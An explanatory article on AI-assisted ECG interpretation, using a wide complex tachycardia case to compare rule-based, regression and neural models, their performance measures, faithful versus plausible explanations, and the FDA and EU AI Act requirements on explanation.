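# Explanations for clinicians in AI-assisted ECG interpretation, and whether simple rule-like features make models more trustworthy

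## How people and computers read an ECG

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a graph of the heart's electrical activity, with voltage plotted against time. Electrodes on the skin detect the small voltage changes that accompany each heartbeat. The test is cheap and painless, and clinicians record around 300 million ECGs a year, according to the review *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms*. Computers have helped to read ECGs for decades. The newest programs use artificial intelligence (AI), and some explain their answers by colouring part of the trace, naming a feature, or giving a sentence of reasons. Cardiologists and computer scientists disagree about whether these explanations help clinicians, and about whether programs that rely on simple, visible features deserve more trust than opaque ones.

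### What the trace shows

Each heartbeat is driven by an electrical wave that spreads through the heart muscle, which contracts and then recharges. The ECG trace shows the same sequence with every beat. The P wave, a low bump, appears as the wave activates the atria, the two small upper chambers. The tall, sharp QRS complex appears as the wave activates the ventricles, the large lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and the body. In a healthy adult it lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds (ms). The ST segment follows and should be level while the ventricles are fully active. If it is a millimetre or more too high, the cause may be a heart attack. The T wave ends the beat, as the ventricles recharge.

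A standard ECG shows these beats from twelve angles, called leads. Six of them (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) come from electrodes on the limbs, and six (V1 to V6) from electrodes across the chest. A wave that travels towards a lead's viewpoint produces an upward deflection in that lead, and one that travels away produces a downward deflection. Comparing leads therefore shows the direction in which the heart activated. The machine summarises that direction as a single angle, the QRS axis, and computes a similar angle for the T wave.

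### A fast, wide rhythm in the emergency department

Suppose a 74-year-old woman comes into an emergency department with a pounding heart, a pulse of 160 beats a minute, stable blood pressure, and QRS complexes 150 ms wide. She has a wide complex tachycardia (WCT), a rhythm of at least 100 beats a minute with a QRS complex of at least 120 ms, though some definitions use a minimum rate of 120 or 150. The staff have to decide where in the heart the rhythm starts.

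Normally the wave reaches the ventricles through the fast-conducting fibres of the His-Purkinje system, which activate both ventricles almost at once and keep the QRS narrow. Ventricular tachycardia (VT) starts in the ventricles, typically outside those fibres, and spreads less efficiently through the muscle, which widens the QRS. Supraventricular wide complex tachycardia (SWCT) starts above the ventricles, and its QRS is wide because one branch of the fibres conducts badly, the wave takes an abnormal extra pathway, or a high potassium level slows conduction.

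The two rhythms call for different drugs. Verapamil and diltiazem slow the atrioventricular (AV) node, the relay between atria and ventricles, and can end many supraventricular rhythms. The American Heart Association's *Part 9*, a guideline on adult advanced life support, rates them as useful for stable patients with a regular narrow-complex tachycardia and as harmful in WCT. Verapamil does not stop VT, and because it widens blood vessels and weakens the heart's contraction, it can lower blood pressure enough to cause shock and cardiac arrest. Opinion is less settled on adenosine, which also blocks the AV node. The American Heart Association allows it in stable patients whose WCT is regular and uniform, partly because the response can reveal the rhythm. *Paroxysmal Supraventricular Tachycardia Treatment*, a 2026 review, advises against it in any WCT of unknown cause.

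The opposite mistake, treating SWCT as VT, usually does less harm, but the patient may get a toxic drug unnecessarily and wait longer for one that works. This is why the old rule, set out in *Approach to the Evaluation and Management of Wide Complex Tachycardias*, is to manage any WCT as VT until proven otherwise. If the woman's blood pressure collapses, telling the two apart becomes less urgent because she needs an immediate electric shock in either case.

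In *Diagnosis and management of wide complex tachycardia in the emergency department* (2022), a study of 306 consecutive cases at one large academic hospital, emergency physicians read 81.2% of these traces correctly. They tended to diagnose atrial flutter and supraventricular tachycardia too often. Four rhythms that start above the ventricles made up 88% of the cases, so VT accounted for at most 12%. Yet *All That Is Wide Is Not Ventricular Tachycardia*, a case report, gives VT as the cause of most WCT in adults. Much of the difference is probably because the hospital study included many patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that researchers often leave out.

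The best clue may be in the woman's old records. SWCT often travels by the same route as the patient's ordinary beats, so its QRS complexes tend to look like those on her baseline ECG, whereas VT can cross the ventricles in any direction. *Ventricular Tachycardia or Not?* (Kaiwan, Budharaju et al., 2026) describes a 74-year-old man with heart disease whose WCT first looked like VT. His baseline ECG showed nearly identical QRS complexes, and a drug that slows the AV node ended the attack. If the QRS complex switches between mainly up and mainly down from one recording to the other, the change is called a QRS polarity shift and points towards VT. Without an old ECG, staff can use a checklist such as the Brugada algorithm, which has four yes-or-no questions about the trace. A single yes means VT. One of the questions is whether the P waves run independently of the QRS complexes.

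### Three kinds of computer reading

By this time the ECG machine has printed its own reading. Most of these printouts come from rule-based programs, which measure the trace and apply criteria written by engineers and cardiologists. The engine in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* is typical. Its inputs include heart rate, QRS duration, ST-segment height, inverted T waves and the regularity of the rhythm.

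*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the printouts of one such program, GE's Marquette 12SL, with physicians' final reports on 159,630 ECGs from a Los Angeles hospital. Physicians had changed 31.3% of them. Where the program had printed "anterior infarct", meaning damage to the front wall of the heart, they deleted the phrase 44.6% of the time. The share of altered reports fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Any change of wording counted, so these are not error rates. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* counted errors directly and put wrong readings at about 39% among 526 patients. Many clinicians distrust the printouts. The program would probably offer little help with the woman's rhythm, because current software labels most such traces simply "wide complex tachycardia"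 (May, Katbamna and colleagues, 2024, *Automated differentiation of wide QRS complex tachycardia using QRS complex polarity*).

Some statistical models use the same kind of measurements, but a fitting procedure uses data from past patients with known diagnoses to set how much each one counts. The VT Prediction Model from the Mayo Clinic uses four numbers: the QRS duration during the tachycardia, and the changes in QRS duration, QRS axis and T-wave axis between the tachycardia and the baseline ECG. It is a logistic regression model, so it multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds a constant and converts the total *s* into a probability of VT, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). *Mayo Clinic VT calculator* (Kashou, LoCoco and colleagues, 2023) describes a web page where doctors can type in the machine's measurements to get this probability.

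Kashou, DeSimone and colleagues (2020), in *The ventricular tachycardia prediction model*, published five worked cases:

| True rhythm | QRS duration in the tachycardia | Change in QRS duration | Change in QRS axis | Change in T-wave axis | Model's probability of VT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT | 182 ms | 48 ms | 134° | 93° | 99.0% |
| SWCT | 130 ms | 46 ms | 1° | 8° | 4.4% |
| SWCT | 120 ms | 36 ms | 48° | 13° | 6.4% |
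| VT | 126 ms | 6 ms | 63° | 30° | 9.9% |
| SWCT | 170 ms | 52 ms | 3° | 89° | 54.0% |

With a 50% cut-off, the model gets the last two wrong. The VT it scored at 9.9% had a QRS barely wider than the patient's usual one, which is typical of the VTs it misses. In the data used to develop the model, it missed about one VT in five, and these had, on average, narrower complexes and much smaller changes from baseline than the VTs it detected.

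*Direct Comparison of Methods to Differentiate Wide Complex Tachycardias* (LoCoco and colleagues, 2024) compares automated models with doctors using checklists. The VT Prediction Model classified 77.4% of the rhythms correctly. The doctors classified 75.2% correctly with the Brugada algorithm, and 65.3% and 84.4% with two other checklists. Two electrophysiologists, who specialize in heart rhythm, applied the checklists, according to *Dataset and analysis of automated and manual methods* (LoCoco, Kashou and colleagues, 2024). A tired generalist would probably do worse with the same checklists, while the model's calculation would give the same result.

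Some models that use measured features are harder to follow than a weighted sum. May and colleagues also fed their features into a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A cardiologist can still name the inputs, but no one could do the calculation by hand.

Other neural networks take the raw signal instead of named inputs. They receive the voltages themselves, typically 500 readings a second from each lead, and training adjusts their internal weights until their outputs match the diagnoses on a large set of past ECGs. According to Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, models on hand-made features need less data and are easier to interpret, but they can use only what someone thought to measure. For WCT, *Interpreting Wide-Complex Tachycardia With the Use of Artificial Intelligence*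 (2024) describes a network built from 3,330 ECGs, only 424 of them VT. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythm identification of wide complex tachycardia on electrocardiogram*, trained another to separate VT, supraventricular tachycardia and pacemaker rhythms. When they published in June 2026, they were still working out which parts of the waveform the network relied on.

### Four measures of performance

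May and colleagues built a random forest on QRS polarity shifts. In their test group, an invasive heart study or an implanted device had confirmed the diagnosis in 103 patients. The published percentages correspond to 48 patients with VT and 55 with SWCT.

Sensitivity is the share of true VTs that the model labels VT, here 37 of 48, or 77%. With so few patients, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 87%. Specificity is the share of SWCTs that the model labels SWCT, here 51 of 55, or 93%. Both depend on the cut-off. If staff acted on any probability for VT above 20% instead of 50%, they would probably catch more VTs but also raise more false alarms.

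The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with VT gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient with SWCT. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every VT scores higher than every SWCT. For example, the two VTs and three SWCTs in the table make six pairs. The VT at 99.0% scores higher than all three SWCTs, and the VT at 9.9% scores higher than two of them but lower than the one at 54.0%. The VT scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

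Beyond those illustrative cases, the same model had an AUC of 0.900 on 241 new pairs of ECGs. The random forest's AUC was 0.927, and the network of Shi and colleagues reached 0.964 for VT. These figures can't fairly rank the three models, because the patients differed and the reference diagnoses were set differently. Shi's team sent only the cases where the network and the cardiologist disagreed to a panel of specialists. This can raise the network's agreement with the final diagnosis or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, because the panel never reviews errors that the network and cardiologist share.

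The likelihood ratio is the measure that most directly shows a doctor at the bedside how far an answer should change their opinion. For a positive answer, it is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate. The random forest labelled 77% of VTs and 7% of SWCTs (4 of 55) as VT, which gives a ratio of about 10.6. For a negative answer, it is the share of VTs missed divided by the specificity, which is 23% over 93%, or about 0.25.

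Multiplying the odds of VT before the answer by the ratio gives the odds after it. If the doctors put the woman's chance of VT at one in three, roughly the share in the whole test group, her odds are 1 to 2. An answer of "VT" raises them to about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%. An answer of "SWCT" lowers the probability to 11%, still too high for verapamil to be a reasonable choice. In a department where only one such patient in ten has VT, the same "VT" answer raises the probability to just 54%.

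### Rhythms a reader can check, and conditions no reader can

A cardiologist can check the program's answer about the woman's rhythm against the trace. They can see whether the P waves run independently of the QRS complexes and whether the trace matches her old ECG. An electrophysiology study can settle the question later. Checking the trace takes skill and time, and some VTs resemble the patient's ordinary beats closely enough to mislead both experts and formulas.

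Some of the most successful AI systems instead detect conditions that doctors don't normally diagnose from an ECG. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested a neural network that uses the ECG alone to detect a low ejection fraction, defined here as the left ventricle pushing out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally find this weakness with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, conclude that the ECG carries information about the heart's structure that a human reader cannot extract. The network can flag a weak heart pump from an ECG that looks unremarkable to a cardiologist.

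The network performed well by the measures above, with a sensitivity of 84.5%, a specificity of 83.6% and an AUC of 0.92 among 13,960 patients at four American centres. Its maker, Anumana, paid for the study, but the Mayo Clinic held the data and the company took no part in the analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the device, according to Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*. A second system, EchoNext, detects a range of structural heart diseases. Its developers trained it on more than a million ECGs, each paired with an echocardiogram, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*.

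In the study by Carter and colleagues, 7.9% of patients had a low ejection fraction, so a positive result, with a likelihood ratio of 5.14, raised the probability only to 30.5%. About seven in ten positive results were false alarms when checked against the echocardiogram. A doctor who knows the criteria for VT has some chance of spotting a false alarm on the trace, but there are no agreed ECG criteria for low ejection fraction. US device rules also restrict the product to reporting a category, such as yes or no, without a score. The practical way for a doctor to check a positive result is to order an echocardiogram.

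## What "explanation" can mean for a clinician

The network that detects a low ejection fraction reports a category without giving reasons. A doctor who asks why it flagged a patient could be asking several questions, and a good answer to one may not answer the others. The woman with the wide complex tachycardia is a better test case because cardiologists have ECG criteria for her rhythm and can check each kind of answer against the trace.

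Suppose the staff find her old ECG. Her ordinary QRS complex lasts 100 ms and points mainly up in lead V6, on the left side of the chest. During the tachycardia it lasts 150 ms and points mainly down in the same lead. A program compares the two recordings and reports a 90% probability of VT, and the doctor asks why.

### Six answers to the same question

In the most literal sense, an explanation is the calculation itself. If the program follows the Brugada algorithm, the doctor can read its four questions and see which one got a yes. If it is a weighted sum like the VT Prediction Model, the doctor can multiply four measurements by four weights, add the constant and get the same 90%. A random forest is too large to work through this way. The developers of a neural network could print all its weights, but that complete description wouldn't help the doctor understand why it chose VT. Even a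 short formula is the same for every patient and doesn't explain why a wide QRS should count towards VT.

A doctor may instead want to know which parts of this ECG produced this output. An attribution method gives each part of the input a score, and for a weighted sum the scores are exact. If the total is *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₄*x*₄, where *b* is a constant, each *x* is a measurement and each *w* is its weight, then each measurement contributes *w*(*x* − *r*), where *r* is a reference value for that measurement. The four contributions add up to the difference between this patient's total and the total for someone whose measurements all equal the reference values.

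A score is hard to interpret without its reference, because the reference can determine whether a measurement counts for or against VT. If a wider QRS raises the total, the woman's 150 ms pushes the total towards VT when the reference is 120 ms, the narrowest complex that counts as wide. It pushes the total away from VT when the reference is 170 ms, which might be the average among a hospital's VT patients.

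When a neural network takes in the raw voltages, its attribution scores usually appear as a heat map, which only marks places on the trace. If the colour lies over the QRS complex in V6, the doctor will probably think of the reversed polarity, but the network may have used the complex's width, its height or a small notch in it.

Neither the calculation nor the scores give a medical reason, which a cardiologist could supply without the computer. Here the reason is that an SWCT usually follows the same route as the patient's ordinary beats, so the reversal in V6 suggests a rhythm that started in the ventricles. Knowing the reason also helps a doctor see where the finding could mislead. For example, a supraventricular rhythm that reaches the ventricles through an abnormal extra pathway also takes a different route.

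In *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems showcased for cardiology*, Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues define a clinical explanation as a clear relationship between features that a person can recognise in the input, the relevant medical knowledge and the model's output. An arrhythmia diagnosis should come with the part of the trace that contributed most to it, ideally an established sign of the arrhythmia. The difficulty is in connecting the medical knowledge to the model's output, since a programmer could make the software print a correct sentence about lead V6 after every VT result, whether or not V6 had any effect on the output.

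"Why VT?" can also mean "why VT rather than SWCT?", and then the useful answer is what would have to differ for the result to change. The Brugada algorithm needs only one yes to diagnose VT, so if the woman's trace got two, changing either one alone would not change the result. Two worked cases for the VT Prediction Model give a numerical example. Both patients had SWCT and nearly the same changes from baseline in QRS duration and QRS axis, but the model gave one a 4.4% probability of VT and the other 54.0%. The second patient's QRS was 40 ms wider, and their T-wave axis had moved 81° further. A doctor who learns this can ask whether either difference has a harmless cause, such as a drug that widens the QRS.

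Contrastive explanations are harder to build for a network that takes voltages as input. Software can gradually alter a trace until the output changes from VT to SWCT, but a real heart might not be able to produce the altered trace. The explanation also depends on which diagnoses are compared, since the features that separate VT from SWCT may be useless for separating VT from a pacemaker rhythm.

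A sceptical doctor who asks for an explanation may want to know why anyone should believe the program. The answer is its track record, which includes its accuracy in patients like the current one, its calibration and its known failures. A model is calibrated if, for example, about eight in ten patients whose ECGs it scores at 0.8 for a condition have that condition. Elul and colleagues point out that the raw outputs of modern deep networks are often poorly calibrated.

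Calibration also depends on how common VT is among the patients. Suppose the woman's 90% is well calibrated in a hospital where one in three patients like her has VT. In a department where one in ten does, the same output would correspond to a probability of only 67%, provided that VT and SWCT each look the same on the ECG in both places.

A track record should also cover cases the model was not built for. A network that can only choose among the rhythms in its training data will assign one of them to any trace, even one showing a rhythm outside that data. Elul and colleagues tried to fix this by giving each of ten rhythms its own yes-or-no classifier, so that all ten can return "no". They trained the system on half the patients from three public collections and tested it on data from seven, with 6,584 patients in all, some of them recorded on equipment not used for the training data.

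Such tests go out of date. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can lose accuracy as patients, referral patterns and diagnostic criteria change. It adds that a model trained at one centre to detect a thickened heart muscle might learn quirks of the local scanner instead of the disease, and it regards testing on patients from other places or periods as the gold standard. A doctor can know all of this without knowing anything about how the model works, so some people would not call it an explanation. It also describes the program in general and leaves out the features of the woman's own ECG.

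Finally, a doctor may want enough information to review the advice independently. In the woman's case, this would mean the two recordings side by side, the measurements taken from them, any missing or doubtful inputs, and a short description of the people the developers tested the program on. The doctor could then reach a different conclusion. For example, if a nurse had placed the V6 electrode differently on the two occasions, the reversal might come from the electrode's position and not from the heart. But the review takes time, and there may be little available when a patient has a pulse of 160.

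### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

According to Basile and colleagues, developers can provide such answers in two main ways. They can choose a technique that is easier to interpret from the start, such as linear regression or a decision tree, or add explanation tools to a complex model afterwards. In an interpretable model the explanation is the calculation itself, so the two always match. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, such as one that measures how the output shifts when a small part of the trace changes. That method has its own assumptions and can wrongly explain a correct prediction.

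The distinction between the two is less clear in practice. Elul and colleagues' network multiplies parts of the ECG by importance weights, which the system displays to the user. Because these weights are part of the network's own calculation, the display is not strictly post-hoc. But the later steps are those of an ordinary neural network, which nobody can follow. A doctor who sees a high weight on the QRS learns that this part of the signal was passed on strongly, but not what the network then did with it.

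A model's size also matters, since a doctor can follow one decision tree but not a random forest. So do its inputs, because a formula with a single weight would be easy to read but would explain very little if its only input were a neural network's score.

A model can be easy to follow and still perform poorly. The early ECG programs of the 1960s used simple if-then rules, and Basile and colleagues criticise them for handling biological variation and noisy recordings badly. An interpretable model has the advantage of letting a doctor see a bad rule, but the doctor still has to recognise that it is bad.

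### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a clinician. These two properties are easy to confuse. A clinician can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but someone has to test the model to judge faithfulness.

*Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) contains an unusually clear example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation, although it was included only as a control. The researchers trained four neural networks on a public collection of ECGs, each for a different condition, and applied 13 attribution methods to them. For each condition, they marked the part of the heartbeat that doctors should inspect under clinical guidelines, and measured how much of each method's score fell inside it. The control ignored the network and scored the trace only by its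 height, so the tallest waves got the highest scores.

For right bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex, 60.7% of the control's score fell inside the region that the guidelines name, compared with 31.9% for random scores. A cardiologist shown a heat map of the control would see colour on the QRS, where the signs of the condition are, and might well conclude that the network had learned some cardiology, even though the map would contain no information about the network.

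It would be easy to make the same mistake with the woman's ECG, because almost any heat map of her tachycardia will look fairly sensible. Doctors look for VT mainly in the QRS complex, which is also the tallest part of most beats. At 160 beats a minute each beat lasts 375 ms, so her 150 ms QRS takes up 40% of the trace and would catch about that share of randomly scattered colour.

The control did worse for ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle, where the evidence lies in the low, flat ST segment. Only 35.1% of its score fell there, slightly less than chance. Among the real attribution methods, one well-known method put 4.6% of its score on the ST segment when applied to the ischaemia network, while a variant of it put 63.8% there. Most doctors would prefer the variant, which matches what they were taught. But Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measured plausibility,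 not faithfulness. The network might have made little use of the ST segment, in which case the map that looks wrong would be the more accurate one. Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) report in *From signal to bedside* that researchers who tested common methods directly for faithfulness found them unreliable.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Some arrhythmias come and go, and a patient's ECG can look normal between attacks. Elul and colleagues also trained their network to distinguish these ECGs from those of healthy people, although a cardiologist had labelled both kinds as normal. A faithful explanation of a positive result would have to point to something in a trace where the cardiologist had found nothing wrong, and a doctor would probably take the explanation for an error.

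The doctor might be right, since the network could have picked up a quirk of the recording equipment, but it could also have found a real sign of disease that nobody has described. A faithful explanation helps researchers find out which by looking for the same feature in other patients and on other machines. An explanation that highlighted a more familiar part of the beat instead would please the doctor but hide this uncertainty.

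Interpretable models are faithful by construction, but they can also be implausible. The VT Prediction Model uses both the QRS duration and the change in QRS duration, which tend to rise together. When two inputs overlap, the fitting procedure can divide the weight between them in odd ways, and may even give one a weight with an unexpected sign. A cardiologist would find such a formula strange, even though it describes the model's calculation exactly.

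### Who wants which kind of explanation

Writers on medical AI disagree about which of these answers a doctor needs. Much of the disagreement is about whether the doctor needs reasons for a particular patient's result or only good evidence about the program.

Doctors tend to ask for both. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine, the people most likely to treat the woman. These clinicians cared less about how the model worked internally than about being able to justify a decision that took it into account. They wanted to see the patient features behind a prediction, compare them with their own judgement, and know when the model was likely to be wrong. Elul and colleagues take a similar view, drawing on the medical literature, and suggest that good estimates of uncertainty may matter more than further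 gains in accuracy.

Interviews of this kind show what clinicians ask for, but not whether getting it improves their decisions. A plausible explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its output would satisfy a clinician who wants a justification just as well as a faithful one.

Drawing on philosophy and psychology, Tim Miller argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and that they expect a few selected causes instead of a full list. On this view, the best reply to the woman's doctor is just that the QRS has reversed in V6, whereas in SWCT it would probably have kept its direction.

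Whoever selects the causes can leave out the inconvenient ones. If a program cites V6 but omits that the QRS looks unchanged in the other eleven leads, its explanation is contrastive but misleading. Miller later moved some way from explaining recommendations. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that software should set out the evidence for and against each possibility and let the person decide. In the woman's case, the software would show the evidence for and against VT and SWCT in two columns, with no verdict.

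The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations in general. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation can never match a complex model completely, because one that did would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the doctor can't tell which cases those are. Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead, and says they are often as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so. That claim needs separate testing on ECGs.

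The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that an inexact explanation can still give real understanding. Scientists learn a lot from simplified models that are false in detail, and a simplified account of a neural network might work the same way. The comparison is fair for a researcher who wants a general idea of what a network does. It applies less well to the woman's doctor, because a scientist normally knows what a simplified model leaves out, and the doctor looking at a heat map doesn't.

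The ethicist Alex John London doubts that medicine needs explanations as much as critics of medical AI suppose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a persuasive theory of mechanism over tested results. He argues that what matters is careful evidence that a system is accurate for a defined task, which favours the track record over every other answer in the doctor's list.

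Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answered in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* that whether patients benefit depends only partly on a system's accuracy on a test set, because doctors have to interpret its output and act on it. A slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could lead to better care than a more accurate one that they ignore or misuse. Trials could settle this, since it is a claim about what doctors do. Bhardwaj and colleagues call for trials in which some clinicians read ECGs with the AI's prediction alone and others also see an explanation, comparing their accuracy, confidence and how often they overrule the AI's errors.

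Durán and Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), make a more formal case for reliability. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability includes checks that the software works as designed, tests of how stable its results are, its record of success and failure, and expert judgement. They doubt that more transparency helps, because an algorithm that explains another algorithm needs justification of its own. They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. The woman's doctor might accept that VT is likely and still choose a treatment for other reasons, such as her wishes or her other illnesses.

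Arguments from reliability are weakest for the unusual patient. A program may be right in 90% of tachycardias but nearly always wrong in one uncommon kind, such as a VT that barely widens the QRS, and a doctor seeing such a patient can't tell this from the overall figure. Lists of known failures and "none of the above" outputs help, but only for kinds of failure that someone has already found or planned for.

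Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argue that current post-hoc methods can't adequately explain individual predictions. A heat map shows roughly where the important input was, but the viewer has to guess what the model found there, and people tend to guess that it found what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues think these methods can help audit a model across many cases, but they recommend thorough validation as the better protection for patients. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the same warning to ECGs, where a convincing heat map could lead a cardiologist to trust a wrong answer more.

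By averaging over many heartbeats, Gumpfer and colleagues exposed failures that single heat maps hide, which is the auditing use that Ghassemi and colleagues allow. They also found that a small change, which stops a method from simply following the height of the signal, kept the maps' agreement with the guidelines above chance for all four conditions. The change raised agreement for the two conditions whose signs lie in low, flat parts of the trace, including ischaemia, and lowered it for the two whose signs lie in the QRS complex. So some of the trouble may come from using methods borrowed from image recognition, rather than from the idea of explaining a prediction. But better agreement with guidelines shows only that the maps are plausible, so the objection about single predictions stands until someone shows that the adjusted maps are also faithful.

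In the woman's case, a doctor can draw on both sides, using the program's record to decide how much weight to give its answer and checking the polarity in V6 within seconds. For the network that detects a weak heart pump, nobody has a named sign to check, so the case for relying on it has to come almost entirely from testing.

### What US law requires for independent review

US law has turned the ability to review advice independently into a legal test. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, explains how it applies the law in guidance that it published on 6 January 2026 and reissued with corrections on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but the four criteria in it come from the statute. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all of them:

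- It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.
- It must display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It must enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software to make a decision about an individual patient.

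ECG software fails the signal criterion regardless of how it explains its output. The FDA counts an ECG as a signal because sensors acquire it from the body, and it counts the ECG waveform and the QRS complex as patterns because they consist of repeated measurements. Software that processes a signal or a pattern remains a device. The agency's examples include detecting arrhythmias and "measuring variation from baseline", which the woman's program does when it compares two recordings. Even five successive intervals between heartbeats, taken from a patient's record, count as a pattern. The FDA therefore treats a simple rule about polarity the same way as a deep network under this criterion, because both analyse the QRS complex.

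The Mayo Clinic's web calculator is a less obvious case, because the doctor types in numbers that an ECG machine has already measured. The closest example in the guidance is software that uses ST-segment changes from ECG reports, together with blood tests, to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The FDA doesn't fault that software under the signal criterion, but still treats it as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. By the same reasoning, a calculator for an emergency tachycardia would probably also be a device, although the guidance doesn't mention one.

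The guidance covers explanation in its review criterion, where it means a mixture of the six answers. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, the inputs and their required quality, and, in plain language, how the algorithm works, what data it was developed from and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, even if its workings are a trade secret. The model doesn't have to be interpretable, since a developer may summarise an AI technique at a level that suits the user.

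However, a summary of the method and its overall performance is not enough without some account of the individual case. In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's records, including a mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. It comes with a description of its purpose, its training on 100,000 cases and its overall performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because the doctor can't see which information from the record went into the recommendation, which variables influenced the result, or whether the test data were independent of the training data.

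The FDA also counts urgency against the software, because it considers that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that people rely more on automated advice when they have to act quickly. According to Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, the agency used to consider time pressure under the recommendation criterion as well, but now considers it only under the review criterion.

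Under a new policy in the 2026 text, the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This does not help a tachycardia program, because it analyses a signal and supports an urgent decision. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

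A product outside the exemption can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The FDA does not require a device to meet the review criterion for clearance, and it cleared the network for low ejection fraction although the network reports only a category. American doctors may therefore get less explanation from a cleared ECG program than the law would require from exempt software that works on written records.

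### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets rules according to risk, deals with explanation more directly. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that their operation is transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. The instructions must also describe technical features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable".

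Article 13 mostly requires providers to report how well the system has performed and to give some help in interpreting its results. It does not require them to build an interpretable model or supply a heat map, and supplying a heat map would not be enough on its own to meet the article.

Diagnostic ECG software normally counts as high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device. The high-risk category includes AI in products that fall under certain EU product laws and need an outside conformity assessment. The amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 lists the medical device regulation as one of those laws, and software that informs the diagnosis of a dangerous arrhythmia generally needs such an assessment.

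The same amendment postponed the obligations. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use in Annex III. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so Article 13 does not yet bind the maker of the woman's program. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. In October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

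Article 86 gives the patient, not the doctor, the right to demand an explanation from the deployer. The right applies if a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on the patient, and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could do this by telling the woman that a program had suggested VT, and that the doctor had compared the recordings, agreed, and chosen the drug on that basis. It would not have to explain how the program computed its 90%.

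But the woman would probably have no such right. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and an ECG program that is high-risk because it is a medical device is not automatically on that list. The list does include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so a patient might have a claim if the hospital used the program to decide who should see a doctor first.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear than that of Article 13. Article 86 is outside the chapter whose obligations the amendment postponed, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply, and the right would already exist. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for Annex III systems do not begin until 2 December 2027. A hospital could argue that the right covers no systems before then.

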